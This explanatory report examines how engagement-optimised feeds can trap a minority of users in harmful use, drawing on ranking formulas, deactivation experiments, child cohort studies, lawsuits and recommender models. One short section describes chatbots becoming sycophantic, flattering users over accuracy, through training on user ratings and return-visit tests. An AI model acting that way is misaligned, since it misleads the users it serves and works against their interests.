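# Detecting persistent harm to users in systems optimised for engagement

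## How engagement optimisation works and what it means to be stuck

Social media feeds, video apps and streaming services hold far more material than anyone could look through, so they use recommender systems, software that predicts how a user will respond to each item and chooses what to show next. Companies judge these choices largely by engagement, meaning recorded use of the service, such as clicks, likes, watch time, messages sent and return visits. An engagement-optimised system is one whose choices a company tunes, wholly or largely, to raise engagement. These systems include some chatbots.

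Companies optimise for engagement largely because of advertising. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide by a working group of researchers and industry veterans, explains that more time on a service brings in more advertising revenue and more data for targeting advertisements. It gives TikTok's two key metrics as retention (whether users keep coming back) and time spent, and adds that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in use. An engaging feed is not necessarily a bad one. The group thinks personalised feeds can serve people well, and warns that the usual alternative, showing the newest posts first, rewards spam-like behaviour.

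### One cycle of a feed

When a user opens a feed, the service starts from everything it could possibly show. Moderation takes out items that break the rules. What remains may run to billions of items, too many to examine closely, so a quick and fairly crude search pulls out a pool of candidates. On X, formerly Twitter, that pool held roughly 1,500 posts in 2023, about half of them from accounts the user followed, according to Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*

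A model then predicts, for each candidate, how likely this particular user is to respond in each of several ways. X (2026) listed fifteen such responses in the notes it published with its code in May. Most are welcome ones, such as liking, replying, reposting, watching the video or following the author. Four are unwelcome: marking a post "not interested", and muting, blocking or reporting. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

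score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + …

Unwelcome responses have negative weights, so a post that the user would probably report gets a lower score. The software also lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author. It then sorts the candidates by score, keeps the top ones, and checks them for spam, violence and similar problems before showing the remaining posts to the user.

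The user then watches one video to the end and skips the next, and the service logs both responses. They become part of the user's history, which the model takes as input at the next visit, so tomorrow's ranking can differ even if the model is unchanged. Engineers also retrain the model on the accumulated records of many users, which changes the predictions it makes from a given history, and the cycle repeats with the user's next responses.

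In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called this a feedback loop between users and the algorithm, and thought that understanding it would take extensive research and experiments. Publishing the code does not reveal much, because the ranking depends on models trained on private data. Users can only respond to what they are shown, so someone who lingers on a few dieting videos gives the system evidence for showing more of them, and then has fewer chances to linger on anything else. A rabbit hole is a run of recommendations that narrows in this way to one kind of content.

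Users can linger on a post without deciding to. Narayanan was glad that Twitter's 2023 formula did not include a prediction of lingering, arguing that optimising for it promotes material people cannot help staring at. X's May 2026 list includes it under the name "dwell".

### How the weights decide what appears

Li and Gao usefully distinguish the two halves of the score. The predicted response is a forecast that can be right or wrong, and the weight is the company's judgement of how much that response is worth.

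Suppose three posts are candidates for the top place in one user's feed. The probabilities below are invented. The first score uses the weights X published in 2023, which were 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. The second score changes only the reply weight, to 5, the value X set in August 2026.

| Post | Chance of reply | Chance of repost | Chance of like | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5 |
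|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political quarrel | 8% | 2% | 5% | 1.125 | 0.445 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 4% | 1% | 60% | 0.850 | 0.510 |
| Long news report | 1% | 20% | 20% | 0.435 | 0.350 |

The quarrel ranks above the photo when the reply weight is 13.5, because replies alone then add 13.5 × 0.08 = 1.08 to its score. With the lower weight, the photo ranks higher, even though the user, the posts and the forecasts are the same.

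The news report does not rank first under either set of scores, and raising it would take a different kind of term. Some platforms survey users about single items, asking questions such as whether a post was worth their time, and train a model to predict the answer. Suppose the predicted chance of a yes is 10% for the quarrel, 30% for the photo and 70% for the report, and this prediction has a weight of 2. Adding it to the second set of scores gives 0.645 for the quarrel, 1.110 for the photo and 1.750 for the report, which now ranks first.

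The example exaggerates what one weight can do. When Li and Gao ran X's August 2026 weights through a simulation built on posts from the 2024 US election, the order of posts barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.995 between the old and new orders, where 1 means no change. Trading one kind of engagement against another may therefore alter a feed less than the published weights would lead one to expect. The factors missing from the sum may matter more. If no term stands for whether the user slept, or was glad afterwards to have watched, the ranking can account for those things only as far as they show up in clicks and time spent.

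### How a chatbot can end up in the same loop

A chatbot composes its replies rather than selecting them from a pool of candidate items, but the loop can arise in its training. In one common method, people rate or compare replies, and engineers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the chatbot until its replies earn higher predicted ratings. If the ratings come from ordinary users pressing a thumbs-up button, training favours whatever pleases people at the moment of reading, which may be a correct answer or flattery. A chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests is called sycophancy.

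A chatbot can become optimised for return visits even if nobody set out to maximise use. For example, a company might test two versions on two groups of users and release the one whose users come back more often. Repeating this a few dozen times pushes the chatbot towards greater use.

Services differ widely in how much they use user ratings or return visits. Ratings from paid reviewers who follow written guidelines influence a chatbot differently from ratings users give mid-conversation. A firm that sells a coding assistant by subscription has less reason to lengthen conversations than one that sells companionship. A chatbot whose makers use neither user ratings nor return visits is not engagement-optimised in the sense used here, though it could still harm someone.

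### What counts as being stuck

People say "addicted" or "down a rabbit hole" about anything from a lost afternoon to a ruined year. Detection needs something narrower. A persistent harm pattern exists when three conditions hold together:

- The user is in a harmful state, a measurable condition over a set period, such as a week, in which use of the service goes with harm to that user.
- The state repeats. It lasts from one period into the next, or it ends and comes back. Persistence is the measure of how long users remain in it and how often they return.
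- The user has no viable exit, meaning no way out that works when tried, at a cost the user can reasonably bear.

Each condition excludes some cases. A single upsetting video may badly shake someone, and the service may have been wrong to show it, but nothing repeats. A hobbyist who watches clock restoration videos for four hours every evening repeats the behaviour but comes to no evident harm. If the hobbyist also endorses those evenings on reflection, this is satisfied heavy use, and a detector that flags it has made a mistake. Break-up videos harm a third user every day for a miserable week, but the user then finds the setting that blocks the topic and sees no more of them.

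Moehring and colleagues distinguish exposure to harmful content from harmful use of a product, such as compulsive use or lost sleep. Harmful use can occur "even if no particular item is objectionable", so a company could review every video that a user lost sleep watching and find nothing to remove.

The words "goes with" in the first condition are deliberately weak. A depressed person may scroll more because of the depression, in which case the scrolling is a symptom or even a comfort. The definition therefore identifies people in trouble without specifying the cause. Establishing the cause requires separate evidence, usually from an experiment.

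### Three kinds of exit, and the designs that prolong use

A user can change what the system shows, stop a session or cut down on use, or leave the service altogether. Which of these would help depends on the harm. A feed without weight-loss videos may be enough for someone distressed by them. If someone watches until three in the morning, better recommendations don't help and could easily make things worse.

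Many services have features that make it harder to leave, whether for the moment or for good. *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues these features on 17 platforms, each with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union. The researchers set up an account as a 17-year-old girl, used each service, stayed away for a week to see what messages arrived, came back, and finally tried to delete everything. They recorded 583 instances of 63 different designs. Social media platforms had twice as many as the rest.

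Three of these designs most directly affect whether a user stops. Infinite scroll loads new items as the user nears the bottom of the page, so the page never ends. Autoplay starts the next video unless the user intervenes, which removes most of the natural pause for deciding whether to go on. Notifications reach users after they have left, with lures such as "People are reacting to" a named person's post. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the European Commission's preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll could push people into "autopilot mode". TikTok calls the findings "categorically false".

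Most services give users some control over their feed, so changing it may look easier, but the controls may not work. In November 2026 the Commission judged TikTok's "not interested" button ineffective at reducing how often harmful content comes up, according to Chan (2026) in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. TikTok rejects that finding too.

Users also face obstacles when they try to leave. Chen and colleagues needed five steps to log out of TikTok and one to log in. LinkedIn made them switch off notifications one type at a time. When they tried to delete a Booking.com account, the site displayed the question "Is this goodbye?" Even when deleting an account is simple, leaving can mean losing the group chat where the user's friends make plans. The researchers cite earlier work on teenagers who gave their passwords to friends so that the friends could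 lock them out, which people do not usually do when the ordinary ways of leaving work.

The catalogue counts features but does not measure how much extra use each one causes. It describes the platforms as observed in the spring and summer of 2024, and since companies constantly test variants, other users may have seen something different even then. A feature that makes it harder for one user to stop can also save another some trouble. Autoplay, for example, suits a person who is cooking to a playlist with wet hands. A list of a service's features therefore cannot show whether its users are able to stop using it.

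### An invented video app

The worked examples from here on use an invented video app with one million weekly users, of whom 10,000, or 1%, are in a harmful state in any given week. The weekly count alone doesn't show whether these are mostly the same people from one week to the next. The app could have many users who are each in a harmful state briefly, or a smaller number who are stuck in one.

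One of the 10,000 opens the app at 11.40 at night to watch a single clip and puts her phone down at two. She is tired and low the next day, resolves to stop, and is back that night. The app logs a 140-minute session, a high share of videos watched to the end, and a return within 24 hours, and the clock enthusiast's log can contain exactly the same entries. A company that aims for time spent and retention will count all three as good news and use them in retraining as evidence that the ranking worked.

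Moehring and colleagues class watch time as an ambiguous signal because people can watch for a long time by deliberate choice or scroll for a long time on impulse. Mark Zuckerberg described a version of this problem at Facebook in 2018, writing that people engage more with content the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it.

The same problem makes a successful fix hard to recognise. Suppose the 10,000 watch three hours a day and everyone else watches one. Together they account for about 3% of all viewing, too little to stand out in an average. If the company found a change that brought all of them down to one hour and left everyone else's viewing the same, total viewing would fall by about 2%. An engineer who had only the engagement figures would conclude that the change had failed and reverse it.

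## What experiments and long-term studies show about harm from social media feeds

No company can learn from engagement figures alone whether its users are worse off, so researchers have gone and asked the users. They have mostly done this in two ways, by paying people to stop using a platform and by following the same people for several years. People then quote the results in an argument about whether "social media is harmful", which mixes up three claims:

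- A platform makes its average user worse off.
- A platform badly harms a minority of its users, whatever happens to the average.
- Ranking by engagement causes the harm, rather than something else about the platform, such as its notifications or the people on it.

A platform could leave its average user slightly happier and still ruin a few thousand people's sleep, even if its feed showed posts in date order. Evidence about the average effect on users, harm to a minority, or the effect of ranking may therefore have no bearing on the other two.

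### Paying people to stay away

The best evidence comes from randomised experiments. Researchers recruit users who are willing to deactivate their accounts for money, then pay a random subset of them to keep their accounts deactivated. The two groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference in mood at the end is probably an effect of leaving.

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow, 2020) reported the first large experiment of this kind. The researchers had 580 people deactivate Facebook for four weeks and compared them with 1,081 who carried on, according to the summary in *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020). The people who left saw more of their friends and families, watched more television and reported higher well-being. The gain in well-being was about 0.09 of a standard deviation (a measure of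 how widely scores spread around the average), enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They also used Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

Allcott and Gentzkow then joined a much larger team that included researchers at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The terms of the collaboration prevented Meta from blocking any result. Their study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025), covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. Just over a quarter, chosen at random, could earn $150 by staying off it for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. The rest could earn $25 by staying off for only the first week.

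Having the comparison group also leave for a week was a sensible precaution. Everyone then knew they were in a study about quitting, so any expectation that quitting would make them feel better would have affected both groups. However, this means the study measures the effect of five extra weeks away, instead of comparing people who left with people who never did.

At the end, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations (95% range roughly 0.03 to 0.09), and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 (roughly 0.01 to 0.07). The team tested 61 outcomes, most of them political, and with that many tests, a few will look significant by chance. After the team's planned correction for this, the Facebook result easily meets the threshold set beforehand, but the Instagram result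 does not.

In everyday terms, the average change across the questions is what one would see if about 4% of people moved from feeling happy "sometimes" to feeling happy "often". The team also gathered other differences for comparison:

| Comparison | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Five more weeks off Instagram | 0.041 |
| Five more weeks off Facebook | 0.060 |
| Facebook's arrival at US colleges, 2004–05 (a worsening) | 0.085 |
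| Five more weeks off Instagram, women aged 18–24 | 0.111 |
| Average psychological treatment for well-being | 0.27 |
| Worsening among US 18–24-year-olds, 2008–2022 | 0.37 |
| Gap between Republicans and Democrats in the Facebook and Instagram samples | 0.48 |

The comparisons are loose because the rows come from different questionnaires. Still, people who were paid to stay off Facebook for five weeks benefited about a fifth as much as people do from the average psychological treatment.

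Earlier trials had found larger effects on average, but they were far less precise. The seven that lasted at least a week gave estimates from 0.02, in a study of 151 people, to 0.47, in a study of 140, with a precision-weighted average of 0.11. Small trials can't reliably detect effects of this size. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), which applied the same method to AI chatbots, recruited 625 people to detect an effect of 0.3 or more. A trial of that size would probably have missed every effect in the first four rows of the table.

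### What the leavers did instead, and who they were

Allcott and colleagues tracked phone use for the more than a quarter of participants who agreed to it, whereas earlier researchers had to rely on what people remembered doing. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer on their phones. Those who left Instagram spent just as long on their phones as before, because they had moved to other apps, including TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat.

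The Instagram experiment therefore compared Instagram with its rivals. If the rivals are about as bad, the effect of giving up all such feeds could be much larger than 0.041. It could also be smaller, if scrolling of any kind makes some people less lonely. The experiment can't settle this because hardly anyone in it gave up feeds altogether.

The sample is also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million people to the Facebook study, and fewer than 1% of them completed it. The researchers weighted the results to match ordinary users in race, education, political party and use of the platform, but they could only include people who would leave for $25 a week. People who couldn't bear six weeks without the app presumably declined, while those who wanted a reason to quit may have been especially keen to join. These are the people most relevant to a persistent harm pattern, and their numbers in the sample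 are the hardest to estimate.

Some results bear on the claim that a minority of users is badly harmed. On Instagram, women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 standard deviations. Every other group gained less than half that, and none of those gains was distinguishable from zero. This fits the common worry about Instagram and young women, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and the evidence that the groups differ is borderline (p = 0.062). On Facebook, by contrast, people over 35 gained more than younger people.

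Neither heavy users nor people who began in a worse mood gained detectably more than others. The 2020 experiment had found that unhappier people benefited more, so this result counts against the idea that the harm falls on vulnerable people. It doesn't rule the idea out, because the team split the sample in half, and a harmed group of one in a hundred would be too small to noticeably change the average of either half.

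### Meta's own experiment

Meta also ran a deactivation study without outside academics. Reuters described it in November 2025, citing a court filing by US school districts suing the company. According to the filing, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on a project called Mercury, and people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The districts allege that Meta then ended the work and did not publish the result. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed.

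Meta's internal finding is hard to weigh without a sample size or an effect size. Meta's objection to it is also reasonable. By 2020, people had been reading for years that Facebook was bad for them, so someone who gave it up for a week may have reported feeling better because they expected to. The large 2025 study guarded against this by having both groups quit for a while, and it still found an improvement from quitting Facebook. The direction of the internal result is therefore probably correct. Whether Meta should have published it is a question about the company's conduct and doesn't affect the estimate of how much harm Facebook does.

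### Why small effects have not ended the argument

American teenagers' mental health has worsened since about 2012, and some researchers blame social media for much of the decline. Sceptics, including the psychologist Candice Odgers, make a good case that something else accounts for most of it. If social media were the main cause, people who quit should feel much better, but in repeated trials they have felt only slightly better. Correlations between social media use and mental health are similarly small.

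Felton (2026) argues in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* that the trials do not test the theory that joining social media harmed teenagers over a period of years, when everyone joined at once. The trials mostly measure what happens when one person quits for one to three weeks, after years of use, while all their friends stay on.

Each difference could matter. A girl who has spent two years comparing herself with influencers may keep the habit through three weeks without Instagram, so quitting would undo little of the effect of joining. A longer break might help more, or the benefit might fade with the novelty. Felton gives most weight to the influence of friends. If one pupil in a school quits, her friends still show her posts at lunch, and any anxiety they pick up online can affect her too. They may also make plans in a group chat she can no longer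 see. Felton cites work by Bursztyn and colleagues on how people stay on a platform partly because everyone else is there, even though some would pay for everyone to leave.

Felton would like to see trials that assign whole schools to keep pupils off social media. The nearest thing so far may be Facebook's staggered opening to American colleges in 2004 and 2005. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared students' mental health before and after Facebook reached their campus, and found that it worsened by 0.085 standard deviations. This was closer to the change Felton has in mind than quitting Facebook in 2020, because students were joining for the first time alongside everyone around them. The effect is about 40% larger than that of quitting, which supports Felton's view, but it is still small. Facebook had no news feed then, so ranking cannot have caused the harm to those students.

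Felton acknowledges that the argument only removes one objection to the theory about teenagers and is not evidence for it, and accepts that economic troubles have plausibly hurt teenagers too. For detecting harm inside a service, the modest version of the question is often the useful one. A company that wants to help a user who is up until 2 a.m. every night needs to know what would happen if that person cut down next week while everyone else kept scrolling.

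### How much use comes from self-control problems

Besides harm to mood, another kind of evidence is whether people use a service more than they want to. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) describes an experiment designed to measure this. The experiment covered six major platforms, and about 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64 took part in 2020, according to a Brookings policy brief on the work, also titled *Digital addiction*.

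The experiment had two parts. In one, the researchers paid people to cut their use for a limited time. Use stayed below its old level after the payments stopped, which suggests that using social media today makes people want to use it more tomorrow. Without that effect, use would have returned to its old level at once. In the other part, people could set limits on their own future screen time. Participants who had this option cut their use substantially. People who always keep to their plans don't need such limits, so these participants must have expected to use more than they planned without them.

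The three economists then fitted a model of habit and temptation to these responses and used it to estimate that people would use social media 31% less if they had no trouble with self-control. For somebody who spends an hour a day on social media, that would be about 19 minutes less.

The 31% figure depends on the model as well as the data, and it is a share of use, not the share of users who are addicted. The unwanted use might be spread thinly over everyone or concentrated in a few people who lose whole evenings, and only the second would produce many patterns of persistent harm. Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real* notes that participants reported losing less sleep and using their phones less to procrastinate or escape anxiety, so at least some of the unwanted use was harming them. The experiment did not change the feeds, so the 31% includes any unwanted use that would also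 have happened with feeds in date order.

### Testing the ranking itself

Deactivating Facebook removes the ranked feed along with friends' posts, notifications and advertisements. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers have to keep the platform and the followed accounts the same and change only how posts are chosen.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking picked for each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, in shuffled order, including how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

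The tweets that the ranking picked expressed more anger than the most recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). They left readers angrier (0.27) and with a lower opinion of those opponents (0.17). Readers also felt slightly sadder, more anxious and happier, so the ranking raised all four emotions the team measured. The team had guessed that it would favour pleasant feelings, since happy users come back. These results held up after a correction for the 26 outcomes tested.

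Users said they wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking makes people spend longer on the site, so an engineer judging it by time spent would have considered it a clear success.

The team also re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by what that person had asked for. This made the feed less angry and less hostile, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. So giving people what they say they want can make a feed both more pleasant and more one-sided. With only about twenty tweets to choose from, though, there may have been few civil tweets from opponents.

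The audit is the best evidence here that engagement ranking does something users don't want. However, it measured reactions to single tweets, and a moment of anger is very different from a harmful state that lasts a week. Its participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Other researchers changed Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months around the 2020 election, and Milli and colleagues report that this had no significant effect on how much people disliked the other political side. Those experiments don't rule out effects that develop over years as ranking teaches people which posts get attention.

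Milli and colleagues cite studies which found that YouTube viewers often reached extreme political channels through links on other sites or through their own subscriptions. Many people had earlier suspected that YouTube's recommendations were gradually leading viewers into extreme politics. When the range of what someone watches narrows, the cause may be the ranking, the person, or both, and their viewing history alone isn't enough to tell which.

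### Following the same children for years

The 2025 deactivation study included nobody under 18. Paying large numbers of children to quit social media would be difficult, so most of what researchers know about children comes from surveys that question the same children every year.

Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health*, used a survey of this kind that began in 2016 to follow 4,285 American children from an average age of ten. In the second, third and fourth years, the children answered questions about whether they used social media, phones and video games compulsively, had trouble putting them down, and felt distressed when they couldn't have them. The researchers use "addictive use" to describe scores on this questionnaire, not a diagnosis.

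A statistical model grouped the children by trajectory, the path each child's scores took over the years. For social media, scores stayed low in about 59% of children, started low and rose from the age of eleven in 31%, and were high in 10%. In the fourth year, 5.1% of all the children had shown suicidal behaviour, meaning an attempt or preparation for one, and 17.9% had thought about suicide.

Children in the rising group were 2.14 times as likely to have shown suicidal behaviour as those who stayed low (95% range 1.61 to 2.85), and those in the high group were 2.39 times as likely (1.66 to 3.43). Given the overall rate of 5.1%, these ratios imply that roughly 3% of the low group, 7% of the rising group and 8% of the high group had shown suicidal behaviour. Differences in everyday symptoms were smaller. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Addictive screen use tied to youth mental health risks* (2025)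 reports that the rising group scored 1.27 points worse than the low group on a scale of anxiety and depression with a standard deviation of ten points. That is about 0.13 of a standard deviation, close to what young women gained by leaving Instagram.

Total screen time at the age of ten did not predict any of these outcomes.

### What a trajectory adds to screen time

The questions about compulsion help distinguish children who chose to spend hours on a screen from those who were trying to stop. Screen time, like watch time, can be the same for both. Repeating the questions also catches children whom a single survey would miss. A girl who has no trouble putting social media down at eleven, some at twelve and a great deal at thirteen would not stand out at the first survey. She would belong to the rising group, which for social media was about three times the size of the high group.

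The comparison with screen time was unfair, however, because Xiao and colleagues measured screen time only once, four years before the outcomes, but tracked addictive use up to the year they recorded those outcomes. Two researchers not involved in the study made similar points in The Star's *Real risk to youth mental health is ‘addictive use’, not screen time* (2025). Jean Twenge said that a child's screen time at ten is probably very different from their screen time at fourteen. Jason Nagata, whose team had found a link between screen time and suicidal behaviour over two years, was not surprised that the link had faded after four.

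Screen time does seem to matter somewhat when researchers measure it repeatedly. *Adolescent screen time, anxiety/depression, and alcohol/e-cigarette use* drew on the same American survey and grouped children by how their screen time changed over three years. Social media use was associated with depression, especially in the high-use groups, but not with anxiety. In *Social support and social comparison tendencies predict trajectories*, about a quarter of the Italian adolescents fell into a group that had the highest addiction scores and spent around five hours a day on TikTok. It is fair to conclude that a single old measurement of screen time is nearly useless. Repeated measurements of compulsion are better, but hours of use are still worth measuring.

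*Time Out* reviewed studies of adolescents that measured social media use by something other than time spent. Of 55 results on depression, 28 suggested harm, 4 suggested protection and 23 showed no detectable association. Measures of simple habits, such as posting or browsing without posting, produced only 3 of the harmful results and 10 of the null ones. So replacing hours with another measure does not help by itself, and the results depend heavily on which measure is used.

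### Symptom, cause or both

None of this shows that addictive use causes suicidal behaviour. In The Star's article, Xiao called addictive use "actually the root cause", but also said, correctly, that the study had not established cause.

A common cause could explain the whole pattern. Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, suggested in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at addictive screen use* that poor self-control might lead both to trouble with technology and to worse mental health. Distress could also drive children to their phones. Lisa Henderson of the University of York pointed out that the study had not tested for this, and said it could become a spiral in which unhappy children retreat to screens that make them unhappier. Some evidence supports influence in both directions, though it concerns games. *Associations in Both Directions Between Internet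 Gaming Disorder and Suicidal Ideation* found that, over one year, Chinese adolescents with a gaming disorder were more likely to develop suicidal thoughts, and those who already had such thoughts were more likely to develop the disorder. Both links weakened when the researchers accounted for other mental health problems.

A child's mood can also distort self-reports. A child who feels wretched may judge everything harshly, including the time spent on a phone, and so score high on both questionnaires even if the phone did no harm. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, parents supplied some of the reports on mental health, which reduces this problem a little, but the measure of addictive use came entirely from the children.

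Allcott and colleagues used their own data on adults to check how badly such studies can mislead. They estimated the effect of Facebook and Instagram by the usual methods, comparing heavier users with lighter ones and following the same people over time, then compared the results with those from the experiment. The usual methods were wrong in unpredictable directions, and sometimes had the wrong sign. No standard adjustment for bias can therefore correct the ratio of 2.14.

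Chris Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University and a long-standing sceptic, concluded that overuse can be a red flag for other problems, typically at school or at home, and that taking away the screen would not solve them. Whether or not he is right about causes, overuse is still useful for detection. A child who reports losing control of an app is more likely than other children to be in trouble, so a service that can recognise such children has found people worth helping, whatever the cause. The study supports the idea of a vulnerable minority, and the children in that minority were not rare exceptions. It is weak evidence that the app causes their problems and no evidence that the ranking does, because it did not measure ranking.

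### What US courts have decided

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, known in court as KGM. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial. The judge refused a new trial in June, and Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July.

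A jury in such a case decides whether a product harmed one person. The verdict for KGM is compatible with the small average effects found in the experiments, because a product can harm a minority of users without changing the average much. The verdict doesn't establish how many others are like her, although thousands of people have brought similar suits. The trial also didn't isolate the effect of ranking. US law largely protects companies from liability for what their users post, so KGM's lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay. Campaigners quoted in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) welcomed both this verdict and one in New Mexico a day earlier as defeats for the industry.

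A broader case reached trial in August in a federal court in Oakland, where the judge was to rule with a jury advising her. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were the first of 29 states to try claims that Meta had broken their consumer protection laws (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). The wider litigation includes the allegation that Meta designed its apps to hook minors despite what its own researchers had told it. All 29 states also accused Meta of illegally collecting children's data. Evidence about large numbers of users would have mattered more here than in KGM's case.

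Meta agreed to pay the states about $17 billion, cutting the trial short before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The judge questioned the lawyers about the details and then approved the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. She never had to rule on whether the states' evidence of harm was good enough.

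## Which signals separate a harmed user from a satisfied heavy user

If a feed badly harms a small minority of users, the company has to distinguish them from the much larger number who use the service just as heavily and are glad they do. The company's logs cover nearly everything users do on the service but contain very little about what they think of it afterwards.

Clicks and return visits are as ambiguous as watch time. People click on a post because they want it or because they can't tell from the headline whether they want it. They return the next day because they found the last visit worthwhile or out of habit. When a satisfied heavy user and a harmed user leave the same records, no analysis of those records can tell them apart. The company needs either an assumption about how people behave or a different kind of data.

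### A user who wants two things at once

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has absent-mindedly eaten a bowl of crisps, takes this for enthusiasm and refills the bowl, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away. The paper's model divides the user into an impulsive part, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective part, which looks ahead. It treats the reflective part's preferences as what the user really wants. The company in the model wants to maximise the user's welfare, but it can observe only how long each session lasts.

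Four numbers describe a session:

- *v* is what a video is worth to the reflective part while it is still interested.
- *W* is what the same time would be worth if the user spent it on something else.
- *q* is the chance, after each video, that the reflective part wants another.
- *p*, or "moreishness", is the chance that a video hooks the impulsive part, so that the user goes on to the next one without deciding to.

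The reflective part wants 1 + q + q² + … videos on average, which adds up to 1/(1 − q), and it gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, the user still can't leave until a video fails to hook the impulsive part. The chance of at least one unwanted video is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on, which adds p/(1 − p) videos to the average session. The reflective part gets nothing from these and loses W on each. So:

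average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Moreishness lengthens the session in the first formula and lowers welfare in the second. If welfare would be below zero, the reflective part keeps the user off the app entirely.

Take v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so that the user wants five videos and gains 2 from each.

| Moreishness (p) | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Session length | Welfare |
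|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (stays away) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A team that kept every change that lengthened sessions would move down this table. Sessions grow from 5 videos to 14 while welfare falls from 10 to 1, and each test looks like a success. At the next step, the user quits without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with zero welfare.

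A second hypothetical user also watches 14 videos but wants all of them (p = 0, and q is about 0.93). Her welfare is 28. The company sees the same session length for both users.

Moreishness isn't always bad. If a video's value v rises with its moreishness p, say v = 3 + p, welfare rises from 10 to 11.5 at p = 0.5, then falls to 5.5 at p = 0.9. Engagement can also mislead when impulse plays no part, as when someone who needed one short video watches a long series of tutorials.

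The model accounts for bad sessions and sudden departures but not for persistent harm, because the reflective part of a modelled user decides whether to open the app and never opens it at an expected loss. The woman in the invented app opens it every night despite expecting a loss. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that moreishness omits a feature of addiction, that past use changes what a person gets from future use. The formula also treats a long evening on the app as almost no loss for someone with nothing better to do (a low W), even if heavy use is the reason.

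*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) splits the decision differently, with the reflective part choosing whether to watch an item and the impulsive part determining for how long. It examines how far ahead users must look to steer the algorithm towards their own interests. Such steering makes logs harder to interpret, because a user may skip a video she would enjoy to get a better feed next week.

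### Judging value by what brings people back

A company that can't trust session length might look at what happens after the session. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, all then at Meta, start from the idea that a worthwhile session makes people more likely to return for a long time, whereas a merely gratifying one has an effect that soon wears off. The inputs are the times of a user's visits and descriptions of the items seen on each. They model the rate at which the user returns as:

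return rate = μ + sum over past sessions of (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

Here μ is the user's basic rate of visiting and s is the time since the session. α₁ is the number of extra visits the session triggers through impulse, and α₂ is the number it triggers through value. Both depend on how well the items matched the user's impulsive and reflective tastes. β₁ and β₂ determine how fast the two effects fade, and the method assumes that the impulse effect fades faster. In most of the simulations β₁ was 4 and β₂ was 1. If the unit of time were a day, half the impulse effect would fade in about four hours and half the value effect in about 17.

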